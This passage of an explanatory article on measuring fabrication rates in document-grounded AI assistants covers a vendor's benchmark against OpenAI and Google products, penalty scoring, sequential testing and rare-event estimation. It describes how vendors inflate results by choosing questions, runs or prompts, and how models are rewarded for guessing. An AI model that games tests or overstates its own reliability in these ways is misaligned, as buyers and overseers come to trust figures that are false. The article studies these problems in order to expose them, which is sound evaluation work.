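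Familiarity with the facts also helps a model answer questions when it does have the documents. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, keeping the logic of each text intact. All nine models answered fewer questions correctly on the invented versions. The error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, rose from 4.3 to 7.7 percent.

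However, the models rarely just recited what they remembered. On questions that required reasoning, only 1 to 3 percent of wrong answers repeated the fact from the original article. A text seems to be easier for a model to work with when the material is familiar, even when the model does read it.

Accuracy was often lower when the researchers replaced about half of the names and numbers than when they replaced all of them. This should concern companies, because their documents typically mix well-known places, products and laws with figures that appear nowhere else.

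A test on public documents could understate how often an assistant fabricates when it works with private ones. Suppose an assistant takes 3 percent of its statements from memory and adds citations to them. If its memory agrees with the documents 99 percent of the time, as it might for well-known laws, these statements add only 0.03 percentage points to the fabrication rate. If it agrees only 10 percent of the time, as it might for a company's internal rules, they add 2.7 points, or 90 times as much. The actual difference could be smaller, because models seem to rely on memory less when they have little to remember. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original number in 29 of the 220 cases where it could produce that number without passages, but in only 6 of the 205 where it could not.

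A vendor can test for this problem with private documents that the model cannot have seen in training, or with altered public ones. For example, a tester could change a 30-day deadline in a well-known law to 35 days, including in headings and summaries, and ask the product about the deadline. If it answers "30 days" and cites the altered law, an ordinary support check can now catch the error. Neither test requires access to the model's internals, so a customer could also run them.

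## A vendor tests its own product with unanswerable questions

Another way to test whether an assistant sticks to its documents is to ask a question the documents don't answer. If it answers anyway, the answer must have come from somewhere else. In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues at CustomGPT.ai published a study that uses such questions. CustomGPT.ai sells a service that answers questions from a customer's documents. The study compared this service with OpenAI's and Google's retrieval products, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 working without documents.

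The team took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a public set with checked answers. They collected one web document for each question and uploaded all 1,000 to each of the three products. Each system answered every question three times. Three AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judged each answer against the correct one by majority vote and were not told which system had written it.

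### Why a wrong answer costs four points

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep making things up partly because developers optimise them for tests like these. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful.

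*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work, gives an example. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in the original SimpleQA set and had an error rate of over three quarters. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

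Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. Do Rosario and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If a system's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

Answering raises the expected score only if p is above 0.8, meaning the system is more than 80 percent confident. Kalai and colleagues had shown that for any penalty k, the threshold is k / (k + 1).

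Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. Do Rosario and colleagues did not tell the products about the penalty. Their test therefore shows how the products behave for customers, who rarely mention a confidence threshold, but it also holds the products to a standard that their makers did not choose.

### Eighteen gaps in the documents

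When the team checked the documents, they found that 18 did not contain the answer they had been collected for. The team had not planned to include unanswerable questions, but they kept the 18 questions and scored any answer to them as wrong, even if it was true.

Such an answer is a fabrication as defined earlier, with two possible exceptions. A product might openly say that the documents don't contain the answer and then offer general knowledge, or another of the 1,000 documents might contain the answer. The team reports checking the whole collection, but describes only what is missing from the one document collected for each question.

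*ERA* (2026), a method for training models to be honest when they use retrieval, treats a correct answer from memory as the ideal reply when the search fails, and "I don't know" as a mistake. This approach suits a general assistant better than a document-grounded product.

### Equal accuracy, different refusals

| System | Correct when it answered | Declined | Unanswerable questions answered | Average score |
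|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 0.862 |
| Google | 97.0% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 34.0% | 16.0% | not applicable | −1.933 |

The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but differed greatly in when they declined. A buyer who looked only at the share of all questions answered correctly would choose Google's product, which almost never declined.

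Of Google's 53 answers to unanswerable questions, 33 were true and 20 were false, an error rate of 38 percent, compared with about 2 percent on the other questions. The error rate would probably be higher for a company's private documents, an expectation shared by do Rosario and colleagues, who did not test it.

CustomGPT.ai's product fabricated less on these questions, but it declined 289 times when the documents did contain the answer, or almost 10 percent of the time. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no sources. Declining was the right response to an empty search, but the customer still didn't get the answer.

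The ranking of the products also depends on the share of unanswerable questions. At the measured rates, CustomGPT.ai would overtake Google if that share were above about 2.6 percent. It was 1.8 percent in the test, only because of which web pages the team happened to collect. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 4 to 9 would also put CustomGPT.ai ahead of Google. OpenAI came first at all four penalties the team tried.

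### Asking the same question three times

The published confidence intervals treat the 54 replies from each product as independent. But they are replies to only 18 questions, and the number answered changed by at most one between repeats. If a product does the same thing each time, the design effect is 3 and the effective sample size is 18. The formula the team used then gives much wider intervals:

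| Product | Unanswerable questions answered | Published interval | Interval for 18 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 16.7% | 9.0–28.7% | 5.8–39.2% |
| OpenAI | 22.2% | 13.2–34.9% | 9.0–45.2% |
| Google | 98.1% | 90.2–99.7% | 79.5–99.9% |

Google's rate is still clearly higher than the others. The difference between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is a single question (3 out of 18 against 4 out of 18), and Do Rosario and colleagues acknowledge that it is not significant. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size, a tester would need roughly 800 different unanswerable questions, or somewhat fewer if the products tend to fail on the same ones.

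Repeating questions measures how much a product's answers vary, but it cannot replace asking new ones. By the rule of three, a product would have to decline about 300 different unanswerable questions, with no failures, to support an upper limit of 1 percent on its fabrication rate.

### Unequal instructions and related judges

OpenAI's and Google's products received a message with instructions to answer from the documents and a phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's product did not, because its platform does not accept such a message with each question. The team noticed this in the logs after the test and argues that it put their own product at a disadvantage. This is convincing for the unanswerable questions, since an instruction to decline should have helped the rivals. Google's product still answered 53 times out of 54 despite the instruction.

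However, CustomGPT.ai advertises an AI "that knows when to say 'I don't know'", so its standard settings may already encourage abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that a model may decline to answer because of its prompt or because it is uncertain. The study's published code includes a stricter prompt that might have lowered Google's rate, but the team did not use it. The team also ran Google's product on a Flash model with minimal reasoning, because Google limited them to 250 requests a day for its Pro model. The 98.1 percent therefore applies only to this configuration of Google's product.

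The judges came from the same model families as the products, and two were the same models that OpenAI's and Google's products used. Self-preference probably mattered little, because the judges only compared short answers with a known correct one. They were unanimous on 98.9 percent of 11,080 gradings. In earlier runs, the GPT judge's vote had decided the result in OpenAI's favour in only 1 of 544 cases. The team did not publish the same check for Google's judge.

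Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as a failure, so the results on these questions do not depend on these judges. They depend on a smaller OpenAI model that classified each reply as an answer or an abstention, and the study gives no error rates for it. Hedged guesses can be difficult to classify. The instructions for a similar classifier in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty, and people could disagree about how much is enough. The three products gave only 162 replies to unanswerable questions, so people could have read them all.

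### How selection improves a result

A vendor can publish a misleading rate by choosing which questions, answers or runs to count, even if every answer is real and every label is correct.

The simplest way to lower a measured fabrication rate is to choose easy questions. Without the 18 unanswerable questions, this study would have missed the largest difference between the products. If 10 percent of a customer's questions had no answer in the documents, Google's product would, at the measured rate, fabricate answers to nearly 10 percent of all questions. A test with only answerable questions would detect none of these fabrications. Deliberately hard questions inflate the rate, as they did with the legal research tools.

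Excluding refusals also changes the picture. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) uses two measures that show the difference:

reliable accuracy = correct / (correct + wrong)

effective reliability = (correct − wrong) / all questions

Reliable accuracy is 97 to 98 percent for all three products. Effective reliability is lower, at 0.94 for Google, 0.93 for OpenAI and 0.84 for CustomGPT.ai, because it includes the questions they declined. It also counts true answers to unanswerable questions as correct, which is why Google comes first. A vendor should publish the number of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, so that readers can calculate either measure.

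Testers may also exclude cases they cannot score. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) set their exclusion rules before the final test of a simulated system, and reported the 18 of 72 units that failed those rules as part of the result. They found no false alarms among 20 components and gave an upper bound of 13.9 percent for the false alarm rate.

Tuning a product on the test questions is harder to spot. Suppose a vendor tries 20 versions of its instructions on the same 300 questions, and each version has a true fabrication rate of 5 percent. If their errors are independent, the best version will show about 8 fabrications on average instead of 15, a rate of just under 3 percent. The vendor may sincerely believe it has found better instructions, but on new questions the rate will return to 5 percent. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*,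 call this the winner's curse. They recommend freezing a shortlist of versions, then using one set of questions to choose between them and another to measure performance.

Even without any tuning, a vendor can repeat a test and report only the best run. If a system fabricates in 0.5 percent of its answers, the chance that it passes a test of 300 random questions without a fabrication is:

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

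If the vendor runs ten such tests with new questions each time, the chance of at least one clean result is:

1 − (1 − 0.22)¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

The vendor could then truthfully report a test of 300 answers with no fabrications, although the ten tests together would contain about 15. The upper bound would also no longer be valid, because a system with a true rate of 1 percent has only a 5 percent chance of passing one such test but about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

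*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, which let some companies test several models privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much chance could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but readers can accept the experiment's result without trusting their motives. The researchers recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently.

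Companies can also choose which studies to publish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. CustomGPT.ai has publicised favourable tests before. Its *Anti-hallucination Benchmark Confirms CustomGPT.ai’s Continued Leadership in Generative AI Answer Accuracy* (2024) announced a 10 percent lower hallucination rate than OpenAI's on 945 questions, and *customgpt beats open ai in rag benchmark* promotes a win in a test by the evaluation company Tonic.ai. Readers cannot tell from either how many other tests there were. The company's 2026 study is more credible in this respect because its own product had the lowest average score of the three tested.

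### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | What it prevents | In the CustomGPT.ai study |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Changing definitions, exclusions or scoring after seeing the results | Claimed for one rule, but with no public registry named |
| Frozen configuration | Adjusting the product or prompts during the test | Yes, with automatic checks of the vendor's own model setting |
| Single launch | Repeating the test until the result looks good | Yes, but after pilot runs that included the unanswerable questions |
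| Released logs | Hidden exclusions and errors in the calculations | Yes |
| Questions drawn by an outsider from real traffic | Easy, familiar or unrepresentative questions | No |
| Sequential testing | Stopping at a lucky moment | Not needed, because the team fixed the number of questions |

Magesh and colleagues preregistered their legal questions, but preregistration can cover much more. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it, varying choices such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong effect, no effect or the opposite effect. A good preregistration therefore specifies the exact model versions, the full prompts and the treatment of refusals, and discloses how many prompts the team has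 already tried.

*Reproducibility* (2025) noted in October that AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting evaluations, includes an item on whether the plan was public or had a verifiable date. In the CustomGPT.ai study, some judges failed to vote on 815 gradings because the team had reached its daily usage limits, and the team added the missing votes later under a rule that it calls preregistered. The added votes changed 12 grades, 10 of them in favour of the team's own product, and raised that product's score by about 0.017. The rule is reasonable, but without a verifiable date, outsiders have to take the team's word that it came before the results.

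A single launch is also weaker evidence when the team already knows the questions. Before the final test, Do Rosario and colleagues rehearsed with 107 questions, including all 18 unanswerable ones. They used the rehearsal to fix faults in their software, and they report no special tuning of their product. Still, new questions might have revealed problems that the rehearsed ones could not. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a stricter approach for a system that writes personalised content. Its developers limited the number of changes they could make, kept every failed attempt, and ruled out presenting test cases as independent evidence for a later version tuned on them.

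Released logs let outsiders check what a team did, including details the team missed, but they don't show tests that a company never published. In this case, the logs show that CustomGPT.ai's product had not received the instruction to decline. They could also settle a smaller discrepancy, since the paper reports both 2 and 4 refusals by Google's product in 3,000 replies, while its published rate of 0.2 percent would require at least 5. The whole test cost less than $900 in fees to the AI companies, so a sceptical customer could repeat it.

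These safeguards don't make trivia questions representative of what customers ask. A representative test would need a random sample of real customer questions, as it would for the legal tools. An outsider should draw the sample, and people who know the documents would have to determine which questions can be answered from them. If too few were unanswerable, the tester could create more by removing the documents that contain the answers to some of the others.

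### Checking after every answer

Testers often want to look at results as they come in and stop once they have enough evidence. But *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the usual confidence bounds are valid only if the number of questions is chosen in advance.

Suppose the two finance clerks want to show that the expenses assistant fabricates in less than 1 percent of its answers. They check the ordinary 95 percent bound after every answer and stop as soon as it falls below 1 percent. They could stop after 299 answers without a fabrication, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of passing at each of these points taken alone, but an 11 percent chance of passing at one or more of them.

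A sequential test keeps the total risk at 5 percent, however often the clerks look. One way to build such a test is with an e-process, which *CELEUS* (2026) uses to evaluate language models. The clerks keep a running score that starts at 1. If they hope that the true rate is about 0.2 percent, they can update the score as follows:

- after a clean answer, multiply it by 0.998 / 0.99, or about 1.008
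- after a fabrication, multiply it by 0.002 / 0.01, or 0.2

If the true rate is 1 percent, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.99 × (0.998 / 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow, and at higher fabrication rates it tends to shrink. In either case, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches 20, the clerks can stop and report a rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

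They would need 373 answers if they found no fabrications, compared with 299 in a fixed-size test. But if they found one fabrication, they could continue the test and still reach 20 after 574 answers, or after 775 if they found a second.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian alternative, which combines the results with an initial assumption about the rate and lets testers stop at any time. It warns that the method can fail if the model changes during the test or if earlier results influence the choice of questions. The order of the questions also matters, and Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, does not shuffle them by default. The clerks likewise have to draw their questions at random and reset the score to 1 if the vendor updates the assistant during the test.

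## Estimating failures too rare to count

Sequential testing lets the finance clerks stop as soon as they have enough evidence, but it doesn't make rare fabrications easier to find. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, they would still have to read at least 300,000 answers. Statisticians who study rare accidents or diseases get around this by sampling more heavily where failures are most likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

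### Sampling the weak spots more heavily

Suppose an assistant's search step finds nothing useful for 5 percent of questions. The assistant fabricates in 1 percent of its answers to those questions and in 0.001 percent of its other answers. Its overall fabrication rate per answer is:

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00051

A fabrication rate of 0.051 percent is about 1 in 2,000 answers. A random sample of 10,000 answers would contain about five fabrications, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be 0.023 percentage points, almost half the rate.

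In stratified sampling, the tester divides the answers into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's rate by its share of all answers. If W is a group's share, p its fabrication rate and n the number of answers read, the standard error for two groups is:

√(W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 5,000 answers from each group, this comes to 0.008 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 75,000 answers to be as precise. The best possible split, with 62 percent of the sample in the small group, would be barely more precise than an equal split.

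The gain is so large because the two fabrication rates differ a thousandfold. For ordinary quality ratings, stratifying helps much less. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that it reduces the number of human reviews needed by up to 12.9 percent in a case where an AI judge predicts people's ratings well in one group and badly in the other.

Without weighting, the stratified sample's 50 or so fabrications in 10,000 answers would give a rate of 0.5 percent, ten times the true rate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real-world conversations, avoids this mistake by keeping its samples separate. Its representative sample contained only 40 messages that depended on something said much earlier. The researchers added 364 more so that they could compare systems, but did not use them to estimate how common such messages are.

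However, the smaller standard error does not reduce the upper bound. The 5,000 answers from the large group would probably contain no fabrications, and by the rule of three, up to 0.06 percent of that group's answers could still contain one. This possibility adds 0.057 percentage points to the estimated 0.05 percent, giving an upper bound of about 0.107 percent. A simple random sample of 10,000 answers with five fabrications gives nearly the same bound, 0.105 percent. To lower the 0.107 percent bound, the tester would have to read many more answers from the large group.

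### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the idea from groups to individual questions. Let P(x) be the probability that question x comes up in real use, and Q(x) the probability that the tester draws it. If f(x) is 1 when the answer contains a fabrication and 0 when it does not, the estimated rate from n questions is:

rate = (1/n) × Σ f(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

A fabrication gets less weight in the estimate if the tester made it more likely to turn up. In the stratified example, the small group supplies half the sample but only 5 percent of real questions, so each of its fabrications has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Fifty of them in a sample of 10,000 give an estimated rate of 50 × 0.1 / 10,000, or 0.05 percent. A fabrication from the large group has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so one would raise the estimate as much as 19 from the small group would.

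The estimate is right on average only if every kind of failure that can occur in real use has some chance of being sampled. If the tester never asks about foreign travel, no weighting can account for fabrications about foreign travel. A tiny chance is hardly better in practice, because the sample will usually miss that kind of failure and the estimate will be too low. Occasionally the sample will include one with an enormous weight, and the estimate will be far too high.

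A common safeguard is to draw part of the sample from P itself. If 10 percent of the draws come from real use, no weight can exceed 10.

For a stored log of N answers, P gives each answer a probability of 1/N. A tester can use a detector's scores to set the probability that people read each answer, record those probabilities, and use them to weight the results. Two-stage checking is an extreme version, in which people read every flagged answer and a small share of the rest.

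### A sampler that learns where failures gather

A tester can use a program to find the weak spots without knowing them in advance, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned nine school arithmetic problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three fairly small models.

The errors clustered on particular inputs. In a problem about a juggler, about 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when 2/7 of the balls were blue. The model could handle most other fractions but repeatedly miscalculated 84 × 2/7.

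To exploit such patterns, the researchers used the cross-entropy method:

1. The program draws problems at random and runs the model on them.
2. It picks out the problems that the model got wrong.
3. It raises the probability of drawing the names and numbers that occur in those problems.
4. It repeats the process, ten times in this study, and then estimates the failure rate by importance sampling.

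In one case, the learned sampler needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. That case was an outlier, and in the others the reduction ranged from none to a factor of about 17.

The 156-fold saving, which was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, also depended on taking a majority vote over 16 attempts at each problem. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when that vote was wrong, which removes random slips and leaves recurring errors. With eight votes the saving was less than threefold, and with four it was only 6 percent. A document-grounded product normally gives its user a single answer, and the researchers expect their method to work less well on single answers.

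The study also shows why small failure rates are worth measuring. On a problem about fish, all three models were more than 99.9 percent accurate with 16 votes, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061 percent of the time and gpt-oss-20b 0.025 percent, a 2.4-fold difference that would not have shown up on an ordinary benchmark.

The paper's title refers to an accuracy of 99.999 percent, but the lowest failure rate the paper estimates is 0.017 percent, or about 1 in 5,900. Below that rate, the method had no failures to learn from. The researchers left nine of the 27 combinations of model and template out of the main comparison of savings because they had seen no failures in about 100,000 problems.

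Those nine combinations most resemble a product that almost never fabricates. For cases without failures, Kim and colleagues could report only an upper bound of 0.00053 percent, based on a million draws. But the draws reused stored answers to the same set of about 100,000 problems. Counting each problem once would raise the bound tenfold, to 0.0053 percent.

### When the search finds nothing

Checking an estimate of how often a very rare failure occurs requires knowing the true rate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models small enough to run billions of times. They generated random strings of text, such as jumbled pieces of computer code, and measured how often a model would choose a particular next token. Running each model on about 4.3 billion strings gave them the true probabilities, and they selected tokens with probabilities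 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tested how closely each estimation method could match those probabilities using only 65,536 runs.

Two kinds of method beat random sampling. Importance sampling searched for strings that trigger the rare token. Activation extrapolation fitted a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary strings and calculated how often values extreme enough to produce the token should occur. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it needs to find at least some triggering strings. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. If a model scrambled its input like a cryptographic hash function, researchers could not find an input that leads to a chosen output, but they could still estimate that output's probability by treating the model's output as random.

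Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust such zeros before scoring the methods, but a real tester would not have those probabilities. An unadjusted zero could badly mislead a buyer, because it means only that the search failed. Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing a method according to which mistake would do more harm. For a catastrophic failure, a method that tends to overestimate may be safer.

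All of this work studied single tokens in models with at most four layers. A fabricated statement can span many tokens, and whether it counts as fabricated also depends on the source document.

### Making a rare failure common

A fabrication can be rare because few questions provoke it, or because the model produces it only occasionally when asked the same question repeatedly. The voting in Kim and colleagues' study removes much of the variation between answers to the same question. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) held the prompt fixed and measured this variation.

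The method starts from two versions of a model, one before and one after the developers trained it to avoid a failure. At each token, the program compares the probabilities from the two versions, which shows what the training changed. It then reverses the change and exaggerates it, so the altered model fails often. In the main example, the model must write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time, and it fails if it writes a plain comparison. At the chosen level of exaggeration, the altered model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts.

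To get back to the real model, the researchers assume that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line as the alteration is withdrawn:

real rate = altered rate × e^(−slope × distance)

The distance is how far the alteration moved the model, in units of the original training change. The researchers calculated the slope from the token probabilities of the 124 failures, which show how quickly each failure would become less likely. They therefore did not need a second labelled batch.

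For the main example, the altered rate is 12.1 percent and the distance is 5.5. With an illustrative slope of 1.5, the estimated real rate would be about 3 in 100,000. A slope of 1.6 would lower that estimate by more than 40 percent, so a small error in the slope has a large effect at this distance.

The researchers compared 41 estimates with direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of attempts. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three. Of the other four, one was about eight times too low and another five times too high. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with only about 1,000 labelled outputs per batch, plus a larger number of unlabelled outputs used to choose the strength of the alteration.

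An estimate accurate to within a factor of three is enough to reject a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 50,000.

Importance sampling can greatly underestimate a failure rate when the sample misses a kind of failure. Reichherzer and colleagues applied it to the same altered outputs as a cross-check. For one function, none of the faulty programs that the real model wrote appeared among the altered model's failures. The estimate was 77 times too low, and even the top of its confidence interval was 50 times too low, so a tester without the direct count would have had no warning of the error.

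Other researchers make failures common in different ways:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers the model's internal activity towards harmful outputs, and can hand over to the unaltered model after the first few tokens to keep the two closer together.
- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.
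- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model alone and copy the partly written answers that look most likely to end in failure.

Copying works because the program tracks weights. Suppose it starts 1,000 answers with a weight of 0.001 each, and after a few words ten of them look suspicious. It replaces those ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, or 0.00002 each, and continues each copy separately. If 50 of the copies end in failure and no other answer does, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1 percent. The estimate is right on average however poorly the program picks out suspicious answers, but poor picks make it less precise.

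### From a small test to a large deployment

A vendor whose product will answer a million questions next year may care less about the average fabrication rate than about whether any of those questions will reliably make the product fabricate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, forecasts this from small samples.

They start by measuring how often each question in a small test produces the unwanted behaviour when someone asks it repeatedly. A single reply reveals only whether the model failed that time, but a hundred replies can separate a question that never causes trouble from one that does so 3 percent of the time. The forecast uses only the ten riskiest questions. If p is the failure probability of the riskiest question among n, extreme value theory suggests that for large n this relation is roughly a straight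 line:

−ln(−ln p) = a + b × ln n

Fitting the line to the ten questions gives a and b. As a simplified example, suppose an assistant fabricates 1 percent of the time on the riskiest question in 100 and 5 percent of the time on the riskiest in 1,000. A line through these two points predicts 14 percent for the riskiest in 10,000 and 28 percent for the riskiest in 100,000. The assistant might look safe in the test and still fabricate more than a quarter of the time on some question in real use.

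Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is much looser than the factor of three in Reichherzer and colleagues' study, but the method extends to questions nobody has asked yet. The forecasts were too low only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

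Most of these experiments used the model's token probabilities as a shortcut. In a smaller one, the researchers instead asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each of 10,000 questions at least 100 times, and the forecasts remained accurate. This method needs no special access, but it took at least a million replies.

The method has the same weakness as the cross-entropy method when a product is very reliable. If an assistant fabricates once in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 questions with 100 replies each will produce about one fabrication. That is too few to fit a line to ten risky questions, because nine of them would have no recorded fabrications.

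### Would these methods work for fabrication?

None of these studies measured fabrication in document-grounded systems. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as in its infancy. Researchers who do test document-grounded systems still tend to count failures directly, as *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* does for legal systems.

*K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a direct count from a financial service already in use in Korea. People assessed 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 for errors of any kind, including outdated documents. Experts examined 434 of the flagged answers and found hallucinations in 224. If those 434 were typical of the flagged answers, and the unflagged answers contained no hallucinations, then about 21.9 percent of all the answers contained hallucinations, which is frequent enough to measure without rare-event methods.

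When failures are rare, direct counts are often too small to give a reliable rate. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) measured how often AI agents that explore databases report something true that their data doesn't show, which would count as fabrication here. GPT-5.2 scored 0.0 percent on two of the three databases and 2.86 percent on the third, which matches one finding out of 35. If the zeros also came from about 35 findings each, the true rates could be as high as 8 percent.

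Labelling is the biggest obstacle to estimating fabrication rates with rare-event methods. Kim and colleagues knew the right answer to every arithmetic problem, and Reichherzer and colleagues had programs check the code, but no program can reliably decide whether a passage supports a statement. At a fabrication rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly all of an AI judge's flags would be false alarms, and a sampler trained on those flags would learn to find more false alarms. People can label 1,000 outputs from an altered model, but not the million that a repeated-sampling forecast might need.

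It is also unclear whether fabrications cluster in a few places, as the arithmetic errors did. In *BALTO* (2026), a small model answered each financial question eight times from supplied figures. Questions that led to hallucinations in at least five of the eight answers accounted for 76.6 percent of all hallucinations. But 95 percent of the questions led to at least one, so the failures were not confined to a small group.

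*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) suggests a more scattered pattern. Models had to match terms in medical notes to a standard list of codes and sometimes invented codes. A few invented codes came up often, but most appeared only a few times. A medical concept's frequency barely correlated (−0.04) with how often the models invented a code for it, so a tester would have gained almost nothing by concentrating on rare concepts.

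*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) offers guarantees about answers that contradict or ignore a supplied text, but it aims to reduce such errors and does not estimate how often a product makes them. It proposes asking the same question several times and having an AI judge pick a correct answer. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that all N answers are wrong is (1 − p)^N. With p at 90 percent and five answers, this is 1 in 100,000.

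That figure holds for one fixed question. A vendor could not apply it to a product that is 90 percent accurate on average, because the product might always get the same 10 percent of questions wrong. All five attempts at those questions would then fail. The experiments by Rautenberg and Schippkus matched the formulas closely, but they simulated the judge by reversing a quarter of the labels at random. Real judges often make the same mistake each time they see the same answer, so adding votes does not correct it.

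### What an outside auditor can use

An auditor with ordinary access can ask questions and read the answers, but cannot see the model's token probabilities or internal values. This rules out most of the methods that can estimate the lowest failure rates.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | Answers, and each group's share of real use |
| Importance sampling from a log | Stored answers, and the probability of drawing each one |
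| Cross-entropy method | Answers to questions generated from templates |
| Forecasting from repeated questions | Many answers to each question |
| Copying partly written answers | A way to continue unfinished answers, and a signal of which look risky |
| Extrapolating from an altered model | All token probabilities from two versions of the model |
| Steering or changing weights | The model itself |

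A vendor that rents its model from another company may have no more access to the model's internals than the auditor does. This can rule out methods that otherwise look suitable. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) points out that an earlier method for choosing test questions relies on the model's hidden states, which most commercial services do not reveal.

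Stratified sampling is the most practical starting point. A customer auditing the expenses assistant can group questions by topic, by the length of the relevant document, or by whether the documents contain an answer. The customer has to fix the groups before anyone grades the answers. It also needs each group's share of real questions, which it can get from its logs. A public-interest auditor without logs can still publish a failure rate for each group and let buyers weight the rates by their own mix of questions.

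Templates could help with labelling. An auditor could generate thousands of versions of the travel policy with different limits, deadlines and countries, ask about each one, and have a program check whether the answer gives the right figure. The cross-entropy method could then search for combinations that cause errors. This test would catch an invented limit of 60 euros but miss an invented sentence about paydays. The failure rate it measured would apply only to questions and policies like those in the templates.

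Asking the same question repeatedly is feasible on a modest scale. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) tested a system that answers investors' questions about a company using 300 of the company's documents. The researchers asked 121 questions, some of them deliberately inappropriate, and collected 20 answers to each, starting a new conversation every time. With 20 answers, an auditor can spot a question that the system gets wrong 20 percent of the time, but will usually miss one that it gets wrong 1 percent of the time.

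Access rules such as LexisNexis's ban on automated queries can rule out even a test of this size.

### When an estimate expires

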